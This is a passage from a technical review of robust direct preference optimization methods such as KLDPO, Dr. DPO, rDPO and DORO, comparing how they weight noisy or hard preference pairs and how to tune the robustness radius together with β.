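| 0.6B, clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
| 0.6B, all near-ties swapped | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.246 |
| 0.6B, wrong top response in every list | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| 8B, clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 8B, all near-ties swapped | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 8B, wrong top response in every list | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Robustness helps most clearly when every list has the wrong response at the top, but only at a radius of ρ = 0.05. The gain disappears at ρ = 0.1. Even at ρ = 0.05, most of the improvement over DPO comes from using the whole ranking, since the other three responses remain in the correct order.

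In the online version, a reward model ranked responses from the current model, and GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. For the 8B model with lists of four, a radius of 0.05 raised the win rate from 23.8% to 28.9%. With lists of two, the win rate rose from 25.0% to 27.7%. This two-response experiment is the closest test so far of online pairwise robustness on a real language model. The best radius for the 0.6B model was 0.02, but on the 8B model that radius gave smaller reward gains than training without robustness, for both list lengths.

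### Shifts outside these sets

None of these sets includes new prompts or different frequencies for existing ones. If the training data are about cooking and users start asking about medication, a label-robust model will have smaller margins on the cooking pairs, but the objective places no constraint on its answers about medication. The sets also exclude new kinds of responses. If all the training responses are short, changing their labels cannot represent how users would react to a long, step-by-step answer. Online training adds new responses, but only ones the current model already generates, and the prompt distribution stays fixed.

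A label-only loss may still help with such shifts by keeping the model closer to the reference policy. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Jian and Yang's version had an average accuracy about one point higher than DPO's when they changed the mix of groups, and a similar advantage when they reworded the prompts. The advantage was only 0.4 points when they changed the preferences themselves, and without any shift their version scored 1.2 points lower than DPO.

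## Telling hard pairs from mislabelled pairs

Wrong labels in the training data are a separate problem from labels that may change after training. A pair with a high loss may be rare and hard, or its label may be wrong. KLDPO gives more weight to both kinds of pair because its weights depend only on the loss, whereas most methods for noisy labels give both less weight.

Suppose the first three pairs in the batch, at margins 2, 0.5 and 0, are cooking questions for which annotators preferred the more detailed answer. The fourth, at −1.5, could be another cooking question, for which the annotator clicked the less detailed answer by mistake. It could also be a request for instructions on making a poison from kitchen ingredients, for which the annotator rightly preferred a refusal over a detailed answer. The model has learned to favour detail, so in both cases it ranks the detailed response higher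 and has a loss of 1.70. A formula that uses only the loss therefore can't treat the two cases differently.

### Dr. DPO picks the most favourable distribution

Dr. DPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, minimizes

−β′ log((1/n) Σ exp(−ℓᵢ/β′)).

Here β′ is a temperature, separate from DPO's β. KLDPO's penalized objective, τ log((1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/τ)), differs from Dr. DPO's only in its signs, which reverse the weighting. In Dr. DPO, a pair's weight is proportional to exp(−ℓ/β′), which equals σ(m)^(1/β′) and shrinks as the loss grows.

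Both methods start from a KL ball, but Wu and colleagues maximize the average log-likelihood over it. A pair's log-likelihood is minus its loss, so this maximization finds the distribution on which the model does best, and training minimizes the loss over the model and the distribution together. The formula, the pseudocode and the gradient all use the same sign, so it is not a misprint. Only the paper's description of this distribution as the worst case is wrong. In the paper's own two-pair example, the pair with the flipped label gets almost no weight.

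The mistake affects a theorem in the paper, which states that the loss under any distribution in the ball is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus an error that vanishes as the sample grows. Suppose the four pairs are the whole distribution. That distribution lies in every ball around itself, and its average loss is 0.75, which is higher than the Dr. DPO loss of 0.51 at β′ = 0.5. The proof changes a sign partway through and bounds the log-likelihood instead of the loss.

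The table compares the weights on the four pairs. The last column includes DPO's own factor σ(−m).

| Method | m = 2 | m = 0.5 | m = 0 | m = −1.5 | Hardest pair's share of the total gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 45% |
| KLDPO, τ = 0.5 | 3% | 7% | 11% | 79% | 89% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.5 | 54% | 27% | 17% | 2% | 7% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 40% | 28% | 23% | 8% | 20% |

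The fourth pair accounts for 89% of KLDPO's update and 7% of Dr. DPO's at β′ = 0.5. KLDPO therefore trains the model mostly on the annotator's mistake if the fourth label is wrong, but mostly on the refusal if the pair contains the only dangerous request. The pair has little effect on Dr. DPO's update in either case.

At the default β′ = 1, the total weight on a pair is proportional to σ(m) · σ(−m), which is largest at a margin of 0 and equal for m and −m. Training therefore concentrates on pairs with margins near 0. A pair at margin −6 gets about 1% of the weight of a pair at 0, whereas under plain DPO it gets twice the weight of a pair at 0. The objective at β′ = 1 is also minus the logarithm of the average probability that the model assigns to the recorded labels, so the loss rises little when a few labels get very low probability. If the probability of the fourth label fell from 0.18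 to zero, the Dr. DPO loss would rise only from 0.60 to 0.69, while the DPO loss would become infinite.

This can reinforce itself during training. All the weights are equal at the first step, as in KLDPO. If training on the cooking pairs then makes the model prefer detail, the poison pair's margin becomes negative and its weight falls, so it does less to counteract the cooking pairs in the next update.

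### rDPO corrects for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, take a different approach. They assume that every label has the same known probability ε of being flipped, with ε below one half, and they change the loss so that the effect of the flips cancels on average. Their method, rDPO, uses

((1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(m) − (ε / (1 − 2ε)) · m.

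The second form follows because reversing a label raises the loss by m. To see the cancellation, take a pair whose correct label has a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, and let ε = 0.2. The rDPO loss is 0.31 if the dataset has the correct label and 1.14 if it has the flipped one. The average, 0.8 · 0.31 + 0.2 · 1.14, is again 0.47, whereas plain DPO would average 0.57.

rDPO's correction has the opposite sign to the label-only penalty ρ · max(m, 0), which gives each pair a finite target margin. The correction raises margins because random flips make the training labels look more divided than the annotators were, whereas the penalty reduces them because future labels may differ from the recorded ones. Conservative DPO (cDPO), an earlier method that smooths the labels, adds εm to the loss and so reduces margins, as the penalty does.

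In the gradient, rDPO adds the constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to every pair's weight σ(−m). At ε = 0.2 the constant is 0.33, which lowers the hardest pair's share of the total weight from 45% to 37% but raises its absolute weight from 0.82 to 1.15. If the pair is mislabelled, it pushes the model in the wrong direction more strongly than under DPO, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. The method relies on similar pairs with correct labels to outweigh it. If this is the only pair with a dangerous request, rDPO retains most of its influence, but there are no similar pairs to outweigh a wrong label.

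The result also depends strongly on ε. Suppose 80% of careful annotators prefer one response to another, and then a random 20% of the labels are flipped. The dataset shows 68% agreement. For an observed share q, minimizing the average rDPO loss gives

σ(m) = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

| Assumed flip rate ε | Margin after training |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 (the true rate) | 1.39 |
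| 0.3 | 2.94 |
| 0.32 or more | No finite value |

Overestimating the flip rate ε is worse here than underestimating it by the same amount. The labels alone aren't enough to determine the rate, because 68% agreement could equally come from annotators who are divided 68 to 32 and made no mistakes. Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation. Even with the correct rate, their theory requires roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs on clean data, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

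### Experiments with flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO in a setting where its assumptions hold. GPT-2-large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, then flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, rDPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. DPO trained on the noisy labels reached 0.88, and cDPO reached 0.83.

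The rDPO experiments also used Anthropic's helpful and harmless (HH) dataset, without adding any flips. Of the four rates tried, from 0.1 to 0.4, ε = 0.1 worked best. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved the win rate over the supervised model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO.

Wu and colleagues trained the open model Pythia-2.8B on the HH dataset with different shares of the training labels flipped. The table shows preference accuracy on test pairs, followed by how often GPT-4 chose the model's response over the dataset's preferred response.

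| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO is ahead throughout and leads DPO by 12.7 points in the last column. A method that discards wrong labels should at best match its performance on clean data, but Dr. DPO's win rate is five points higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with none. It also rose, from 53.6% to 56.7%, in a repeat with a different sampling temperature. The win rate probably reflects something besides how well the model learned the annotators' preferences. The accuracy figures, which fall steadily as more labels are flipped, are easier to interpret.

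Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage without added flips to wrong labels already in HH, which fits the finding that ε = 0.1 works well there. But reducing the weight of difficult pairs may raise average scores even when their labels are right. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compared DPO runs on subsets of 5,000 pairs and found that pairs with large differences in quality scores produced better models than pairs with small ones. (Pairs with small differences are also easier to mislabel, so the two explanations overlap.)

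In Jian and Yang's comparison, natural label noise should matter little because a reward model chose the preferred responses. They had the model complete the opening words of short social media posts, then scored the completions for fear and anger. Without flips or shift, Dr. DPO reached 84.2% accuracy on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 88.8% for DPO, and its worst-group accuracy was also about five points lower. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, its average accuracy was two points lower than DPO's, but its worst-group accuracy was higher, at 81.4% compared with 77.8%. Reducing the weight of high-loss pairs can therefore lower average accuracy on clean data, but it does not always lower worst-group accuracy.

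rDPO did best in Jian and Yang's tests with randomly flipped labels, which used the same kind of data, although the highest ε they tried was 0.2, below the true flip rate in four of the six settings.

The other test imitated an attacker who flips the pairs with the largest reward differences, which violates rDPO's assumption that every label is equally likely to flip. Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates, and the label-only loss did well at high ones. A plausible reason is that at low rates enough clear, correct pairs remain to teach the right preference, so the flipped pairs have high losses and Dr. DPO gives them less weight. When the attacker has flipped most of the clear pairs, the model may learn the reversed preference first, and Dr. DPO would then give less weight to the correct pairs. The label-only loss limits the margins of pairs the model already fits, so it doesn't depend on identifying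 which labels are wrong.

None of these experiments included KLDPO, so the best evidence on how much wrong training labels hurt it comes from outside preference learning.

### What supervised learning found about outliers

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied why DRO often performed poorly on real classification tasks. They note that Hu and colleagues had already found it less accurate than ordinary training in experiments. Zhai and colleagues attributed the poor performance to robust training's focus on high-loss examples, which include a disproportionate number of outliers and wrong labels.

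They tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. They trained a small neural network in the ordinary way and with two forms of DRO. One form used a chi-squared ball, and the other minimized conditional value at risk, the average loss on the hardest share of the data. Both robust versions were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy jumped up and down between steps.

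Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under ordinary training, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, DRO was stable and performed well. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but DRO again got much worse. The flips are clearer evidence that wrong labels harm DRO, because the removals probably also took out examples that were unusual but correct. Zhai and colleagues don't claim that their procedure separates these from mislabelled examples.

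The proposed remedy, DORO, discards the fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. *DORO* reports better performance and stability than DRO on COMPAS and on larger image and text datasets. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes the trimming as an "optimistic" layer added to the usual pessimistic one.

With KL weights and a quarter of the batch trimmed, the fourth pair gets no weight and the other three get 16%, 33% and 51% at τ = 0.5. Trimming solves the problem if the fourth label is wrong, but if the pair is the poison request, the model learns nothing from it.

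Trimming relies on the protected group being larger than the share discarded, ε. Zhai and colleagues recommend setting ε at least as high as the true noise level. If 5% of labels are wrong and dangerous requests make up 1% of the data, trimming 5% could discard every dangerous request. A discarded pair also contributes no gradient, so trimming will discard it again the next time it appears unless training on similar pairs lowers its loss.

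*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticizes DORO's filtering as a heuristic without a convergence guarantee and shows that it can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. Part of the difficulty is that the filter relies on the current model's losses, and a model that has fitted the wrong labels will assign high losses to the right ones.

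### Relabelling a sample before choosing

Telling hard pairs from mislabelled ones requires information from outside the loss. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scores both responses in each pair with a reward model to check the recorded order, and uses a language model to label the pair's task, difficulty and safety. Chowdhury and colleagues mention another approach, flipping some of the suspect labels, but did not test it against rDPO. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) objects that filters based on reward models, GPT scores or human labelling ignore the model being trained. Starting with high-loss pairs answers that objection, because the model being trained determines which pairs people or another model then judge.

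A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Train DPO on half of the pairs, compute the losses on the other half, then swap the halves. A model can memorize wrong labels it has trained on, which would hide them.
2. Draw one random sample from the pairs with the highest losses and another from the rest. Add every high-loss pair that concerns safety.
3. Ask several annotators to judge each pair without seeing the original label.
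4. Sort the pairs into wrong labels, contested judgements, and correct labels on hard pairs, and estimate the size of each category.

Checking whether a high-loss pair is mislabelled requires several new judgements, because many of these pairs reflect sincere minority opinions. If 88% of people prefer one response, a perfect model still has a high loss on the 12% of labels that go the other way, and a new annotator will disagree with 88% of those labels. Five new annotators will all disagree with such a label about half the time. It may be necessary to ask the original annotator for a reason to tell a mistake from a real difference of opinion.

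Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, and the developer samples 200 of the 500 with the highest losses and 200 of the other 9,500. According to the new judgements, 60% of the labels in the first sample are wrong and 5% in the second, with margins of error of about 7 and 3 points. This suggests about 300 wrong labels among the high-loss pairs and 475 elsewhere, or roughly 8% overall.

rDPO needs the overall rate of 8%, and its formula does not work at 60%. For KLDPO, the rate among high-loss pairs matters more. If those pairs resemble one another and a share e of their labels is wrong, their combined effect on the model is roughly proportional to 1 − 2e. At 60% this is negative, so raising their weight moves the model in the wrong direction. Trimming all 500 high-loss pairs would remove the 300 wrong labels and 200 correct ones, and would leave the other 475 errors in place.

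If the high-loss labels are mostly right, KLDPO is a reasonable choice, as is group-robust DPO if the hard pairs come from known groups. If errors are common but about equally likely across the dataset, rDPO fits better. Dr. DPO or trimming suits data in which most high-loss labels are wrong and the rare pairs that matter are few enough to check by hand. Many datasets will be mixed, and the developer can then combine methods by correcting the errors found, exempting the verified pairs from trimming, trimming a small share of the unchecked pairs, and applying KL weights to the rest.

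If the fourth label in the batch of four is wrong, correcting it changes the pair's margin from −1.5 to 1.5 and lowers its KLDPO weight at τ = 0.5 from 79% to 16%. If the pair turns out to be the poison request, it keeps its label and its 79% weight. The developer should then also collect more examples of dangerous requests, since so much weight on a single pair may teach the model to refuse that one question and little else.

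## Setting the radius together with β

Both β and the robustness radius are meant to keep a model from relying too heavily on its preference data. β sets the distance h = m/β that the policy must move from the reference policy to express a given margin m, while the radius changes the target margins. Changes to β and the radius can reinforce or cancel each other.

### Label-only sets

When only the labels can change, a pair with a single label has a target margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), so its target log-ratio gap is

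h = log((1 − ρ)/ρ) / β.

With ρ = 0.05, this is about 29 nats (units of natural logarithm) at β = 0.1 and 5.9 nats at β = 0.5. Training can raise the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of 19^10, or about 6 trillion, at β = 0.1 and by a factor of 19², or 361, at β = 0.5.

Raising either β or the radius lowers the target, so their effects add up. Lowering β offsets the effect of a larger radius. All three settings below give the same target for a pair whose labels all agree, but they treat pairs with conflicting labels differently.

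| β | ρ | Target gap, all labels agree | 70% agree | 60% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.003 | 29 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 29 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 29 | 5.6 | 0 |

β divides every gap by the same number, and without a radius it sets no limit at all on a unanimous pair. The radius caps unanimous pairs and erases the most contested ones. Neither can fully replace the other.

### KL balls

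For KLDPO the answer depends on whether labels conflict. Suppose a share q of the labels on some type of pair favours one response, the model can set the margin of each type separately, and the weights come from the whole dataset. Setting the derivative of the penalized objective τ log Z to zero then gives

h = log(q/(1 − q)) / (β(1 + 1/τ)).

Plain DPO would reach the same gap with β(1 + 1/τ) in place of β, so on contested pairs KL robustness has the same effect as raising β. At τ = 0.5, for example, a β of 0.1 acts like 0.3.

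When all the labels for a pair agree, neither method has a finite target margin. In the batch of four, the pair at margin −1.5 supplies 89% of KLDPO's update at τ = 0.5. If β is 0.1, raising that margin to 0 requires changing the difference in log-ratios between the two responses by 15 nats. A KL ball can therefore push the policy further from the reference on hard pairs, so it is not conservative in the same sense as β, which penalizes distance from the reference.

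Dr. DPO reverses the sign of the temperature, so its equivalent β is β(1 − 1/β′). This is half of β at β′ = 2 and zero at the default β′ = 1, where even contested pairs lose their finite target. Real training may stop long before this matters. With 40% of labels flipped and β = 0.1, Wu and colleagues measured a KL divergence from the reference policy of 7.96 for Dr. DPO and 8.32 for DPO.

Stopping early also changes the effect of a given τ. For small margins the loss is roughly 0.69 − βh/2, so KLDPO's weights are roughly proportional to exp(−βh/(2τ)) and depend on β and τ only through their ratio. A small β brings all the losses close to 0.69. The next table holds the gaps of the four pairs at their values for β = 0.1 (20, 5, 0 and −15 nats) and varies the parameters.

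| β | τ | Weights at gaps 20, 5, 0, −15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 3%, 7%, 11%, 79% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 21%, 24%, 25%, 30% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 2%, 9%, 15%, 73% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | Over 99.9% on the last pair |

In the last row the weights are close to e^(−h), so a pair whose h is one nat lower gets almost three times the weight. Even if the gaps were only 2, 0.5, 0 and −1.5 nats, the hardest pair would get 72% of the weight, although all four losses would lie between 0.68 and 0.71. Rounding is a problem when the losses are this close. Xu and colleagues loaded their Llama models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers near 0.69 are 0.004 apart. At τ = 0.005, rounding a loss to this format can change its weight by almost half, so an implementation should compute these losses in 32 bits.

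A smaller β narrows the spread of losses, but this effect fades if training goes on long enough. Where labels conflict, the data determine the final margins, so dividing β by ten eventually makes the log-ratio gaps ten times as large, and the losses spread out again. A τ that suits the first epoch may then be far too small.

### Wasserstein balls

The gradient norm in WDPO's penalty grows with β. If the penalty is the root of the average squared norm, as in the theory, it scales with β just as the gradient of the DPO loss does, so changing β doesn't alter the balance between them. Xu and colleagues' implementation squares the norm, so its penalty scales with β². With that version, cutting β by a factor of ten requires multiplying the penalty weight ρ₀ by ten to keep the same balance at the same margins.

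### Why the published values do not transfer

Xu and colleagues used these settings:

| Experiment | β | τ (KLDPO) | ρ₀ (WDPO) | Extra weight per nat of lower gap, near h = 0 | β(1 + 1/τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, emotions | 0.1 | 0.5 to 1 | 50 to 100 | 5 to 11% | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, pairs of objectives | 0.01 | 1 to 5 | 0.005 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 0.5% | 0.012 to 0.02 |
| Llama 1B, leaderboard | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.005 to 0.01 | 5 to 11% | 0.11 to 0.21 |
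| Llama 3B and 8B, leaderboard | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.01 | 0.005 (3B only) | 65 to 172% | 1.0 to 2.0 |

The GPT-2 runs and the 1B leaderboard runs tilt the weights equally per nat of gap, even though their temperatures differ by a factor of ten. The 3B and 8B runs tilt them far more. The last column applies only where labels conflict, which they don't in the leaderboard data, because a reward model picked the best and worst of ten responses. The gaps also differ between setups because they add up over tokens, and GPT-2 generated at most 64 new tokens while Llama could generate 1,024.

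In the second row, where β = 0.01 and τ = 5, one pair gets twice the weight of another only if their gaps differ by about 350 nats or more. Yet Xu and colleagues report that KLDPO beat DPO with these temperatures. Either the gaps were very large or something other than the reweighting produced much of the improvement.

For WDPO, the product ρ₀β² is about a million times larger in the GPT-2 runs than in the Llama runs. With ρ₀ = 0.01 and β = 0.01, a pair at margin 0 reaches a penalty of 0.01 only if its gap changes by 200 nats per unit of embedding distance. With GPT-2's largest setting, 0.2 nats per unit is enough. Measuring the penalty in a new setup is therefore safer than copying ρ₀.

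### Is β already a robustness radius?

Wu and colleagues argue that plain DPO is already a form of DRO, with β standing in for the radius. They start from the problem of maximizing expected reward over all policies within a KL distance η of the reference policy. β is the multiplier on that constraint, and they quote a lemma that gives

β = √(V/(2η)),

where V is the variance of the reward under the reference policy. A larger η means a smaller β. (This is the relation between τ and the implied radius of a KL ball, and it too is only approximate. For two equally likely responses with rewards 0 and 1, it gives η = 12.5 at β = 0.1, but no policy over two such responses can be further than log 2 ≈ 0.69 from the reference.)

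But this ball contains policies, and training picks the best one in it, so enlarging η gives the policy more freedom rather than making training more cautious, as enlarging an ambiguity set would. The result supports the narrower claim that a poor reference policy calls for a small β.

Their experiments fit that claim. They degraded the supervised stage before DPO but left the preference pairs unchanged. On film reviews, when all the supervised data came from the untuned GPT-2-large, β = 0.01 gave better results than 0.1. On the helpful and harmless dataset, they mixed rejected responses into the supervised data, and the best β fell as the share of rejected responses rose. However, lowering β did not make up for flipped labels. With 40% flipped, no β they tried matched the results of training on clean pairs.

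By contrast, *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that a KL-regularized policy is the best response to an adversary who may lower the rewards within limits. For a single choice of response, and in DPO's notation (the paper's β is the inverse of DPO's), the adversary can subtract any Δr(y) for which the average of exp(Δr/β) under the reference policy is at most 1. For every reward the adversary can produce, the policy's expected reward is at least E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), the value of the regularized objective. The most damaging choice is Δr = β log(π/π_ref), which is DPO's implicit reward.

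Here a larger β gives more protection. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result, which concerns a bad reference policy rather than a wrong reward. β should be lower if the reference is in doubt and higher if the labels are, so adjusting β alone can't account for doubt about both.

The protected set also covers only small drops in users' taste for common responses. If the reference policy writes a response half of the time, the adversary can lower its reward by at most 0.07 at β = 0.1. New users who dislike that response by a full unit of reward are therefore outside the set. The guarantee is a lower bound on average reward, so we cannot tell from it how close the policy comes to the best answers for those users.

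### Is the KL penalty strong enough?

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL regularization isn't enough to prevent overoptimization, even without any shift in preferences. An overoptimized model moves towards responses that the data barely cover, where the learned reward is unreliable. The model gets worse while its apparent reward still rises.

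Suppose the reference policy generates a response once in a thousand tries. A policy that always generates it has a KL divergence of log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 from the reference, so the penalty is 0.69 units of reward at β = 0.1. If the learned reward overrates the response by 1, this penalty is too small to stop the policy from choosing it. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the response's rarity, but statistical error grows roughly with the square root. Making the response 100 times rarer adds only 0.46 to the penalty and multiplies the statistical error by about 10.

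Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average of π/π_ref under π, which is 1,000 for this policy. The known guarantees for DPO require enough data to cover the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. Their method, χPO, needs only enough data to cover the policy one wants to compete with, and it never ends up much worse than the reference. It adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, which in the code replaces log(π/π_ref) in the margin with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). To reach the margin of 2.94 at β = 0.1 without changing the rejected response's probability, χPO has to multiply the preferred response's probability by 27. DPO has to multiply it by 6 trillion, which is possible only if the response starts out extremely unlikely.

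χPO's guarantee still assumes labels from one fixed Bradley-Terry model. It protects against missing data, whereas an ambiguity set protects against data that will change. One could use χPO's margin inside a robust loss to get both, though the combination would need its own tuning.

### Sampling error or a real shift

Covering sampling error takes a far smaller radius than covering a real shift. In a small chi-squared ball, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus √ρ standard deviations, while the upper 95% confidence limit for an average is 1.64 standard errors above it. The two are equal when ρ ≈ 2.7/n for a fixed model, or 0.00027 for 10,000 pairs. Covering a group's growth from 5% to 50% of the data takes a radius of 4.26, about 16,000 times larger.

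Theory rarely gives a usable value for a radius meant to cover sampling error. *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information* (2020) notes that the formulas contain unknown constants and tend to be too conservative even when those constants can be estimated, and it recommends cross-validation instead. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) also chooses the parameter by performance on data not used for fitting.

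Cross-validation is poorly suited to choosing a radius for a real shift, because the held-out pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs. Jian and Yang selected their radii by average accuracy on unshifted validation pairs. This rightly kept the test shifts out of the tuning, but it favored the radii that worked best without a shift.

The size of a distribution shift has to be estimated from something other than the training loss. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) finds that its error bounds favour DRO when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, since the radius can encode that size. The bounds can favour robust satisficing, a related method without a fixed radius, when the direction is known but the size is highly uncertain.

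*Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses estimated probabilities to set the costs of changing the data. Changing a two-valued feature costs log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 if it has a 95% chance of staying the same, and 1.39 if that chance is 80%. Applied to preference labels, this method would assign a lower cost to flipping a doubtful label than to flipping a clear one.

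### A procedure

1. Train plain DPO with a few values of β and judge the generated responses, not only the loss. If the reference policy is poor, include small values. Fix the length of training too, since stopping early is a further restraint.
2. Estimate the size of the expected shift. Suppose the training population agrees on 88% of labels, and new users reverse 30% of 300 relabelled pairs instead of the expected 21%. Their agreement with the majority is then about 76%, which suggests a label radius of 0.12. With so few pairs, anything from 0.05 to 0.19 is plausible.
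3. Convert the size into the method's own parameter. For KLDPO with a small radius, τ ≈ s/√(2ρ), where s is the standard deviation of the losses in the pilot run. With s = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, τ is about 0.11. Log the implied radius during training, or solve for τ at every step.
4. Search over β and the radius together, but choose a grid on which they don't cancel. For label-only sets one can vary ρ and the target gap. For KLDPO, β and β/τ are more informative than β and τ, and for WDPO the natural pair is β and βρ₀.
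5. Tune on shifts that differ from the one in the final test. One group of annotators can serve for tuning, for example, and another for testing.

For the last step, *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) offers an alternative to picking the radius with the lowest validation loss. It selects a radius at which the robust objective is at least as high as the actual average loss on 90% or more of the validation batches. For DPO, the batches should contain a simulated shift. The developer should take the smallest radius that passes, then check that the model has learned something, because an untrained model, whose average and worst-case losses are equal, passes on every batch.

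The published experiments are little help in choosing the radius and β together, because they don't show how the best radius changes with β. Jian and Yang kept β at 0.1 throughout, and Xu and colleagues used one β in each setup.

### Signs of too much caution

The clearest sign is that the gaps stay near zero. Gaps are a better measure than losses or margins. At β = 0.01, a pair with a gap of 20 nats still has a loss of 0.60, so a developer looking at the loss could think the model had barely changed. The KL divergence from the reference policy on new responses is a useful second check.

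Quality on unshifted data should fall only a little. In the UltraFeedback experiment in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, DPO had an average reward-model score of 877 when the training labels were clean. DPO-PRO scored 924 at ρ = 0.008, 913 at 0.03 and 781 at 0.1. Under the heaviest noise, DPO-PRO scored about 499 at both larger radii, compared with 400 for DPO. Raising ρ from 0.03 to 0.1 lowered the clean-label score by about 130 points without improving the score under the heaviest noise. Jian and Yang found a similar pattern on Llama-3.2-1B, where moderate label radii helped and large ones reduced accuracy, while the group radius mattered little.

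A model that stays close to the reference policy also keeps the reference's faults. Suppose the reference answers a dangerous request harmfully 10% of the time and refuses otherwise, and 70% of annotators prefer the refusal. DPO-PRO's target margin at ρ = 0.1 is then 0.22. At β = 0.1, this margin raises the log-odds of refusal by 2.2 nats over the reference, which lowers the rate of harmful answers to 1.2%. At β = 0.5, the rate falls only to 6.7%. If only 60% of annotators prefer the refusal, the target margin is zero and the rate stays at 10% for every β. A low worst-case loss would not reveal this problem, but comparing the trained model with the reference on a fixed set of dangerous prompts would.

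If the gaps are small even on pairs with unanimous labels, lowering β is a reasonable first step. If they are small only on contested pairs, the radius is the more likely cause. The developer can set the label radius to zero for safety pairs that several people have checked and leave it unchanged for other pairs.

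## Robustness in the reward model or in the preference loss

RLHF fits a reward model before it optimizes the policy, so developers can add robustness in more places than they can with DPO. They can add it to the reward model's loss, to the policy optimization step, or to both. In an idealized setting, all three choices lead to the same policy as robust DPO.

### When the choice makes no difference

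Mandal and colleagues fit a robust reward model r by solving

min over r of max over P with D(P, P̂) ≤ ρ of E[−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))].

Replacing the reward r with β log(π/π_ref) gives robust DPO. If the models can represent any function, every reward has a policy with the same margins, and every policy has such a reward. Robust reward learning and robust DPO then have the same solutions, and optimizing the policy exactly against the robust reward gives the robust DPO policy.

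Their robust policy step is

max over π of min over P with D(P, P̂) ≤ ρ of E[v(x)], where v(x) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)).

Here P is a distribution over prompts, and v(x) is the policy's average reward on prompt x minus the usual penalty. This step doesn't help a policy with unlimited capacity, because the policy π_r from the derivation of DPO already has the highest possible v on every prompt and therefore the highest average v under any P.

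Real models have to trade some prompts off against others, so the weights matter. The preference data also don't determine the reward for responses that nobody compared. Reinforcement learning generates such responses and trains the model on their scores, while DPO changes their probabilities only as a side effect of training on other responses.

### The robust policy step

The reward model is trained as in robust DPO, by finding the worst-case weights for each batch and then taking a gradient step. The policy step generates a response to each prompt, computes its reward minus the KL penalty, and gives more weight to the prompts that score worst. In their experiments, Mandal and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They tried applying the weights to PPO's rewards and to its loss, and chose the rewards because that did slightly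 better.

Comparing scores across prompts causes a problem that robust DPO doesn't have. The Bradley-Terry model determines only reward differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding 2 to every reward for one prompt leaves the fit to the preference data unchanged. It doesn't affect the ordinary policy step either, but it can change the robust step. If two prompts have v = 1.0 and v = 0.2, the robust step gives more weight to the second, but after 2 is added to the second prompt's rewards, it gives more weight to the first. The weights therefore depend partly on an arbitrary constant. Subtracting the average reward of a few reference responses to each prompt would remove this constant, but the objective as written doesn't do this.

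With one response per prompt, the weights also can't separate a difficult prompt from an unlucky response to an easy one.

### What each route achieved

Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. They then tested the models on pairs from two other sources, HHH Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT-Bench (multi-turn conversations). The table gives the percentage of pairs that the Gemma models ranked correctly, for some of the better radii.

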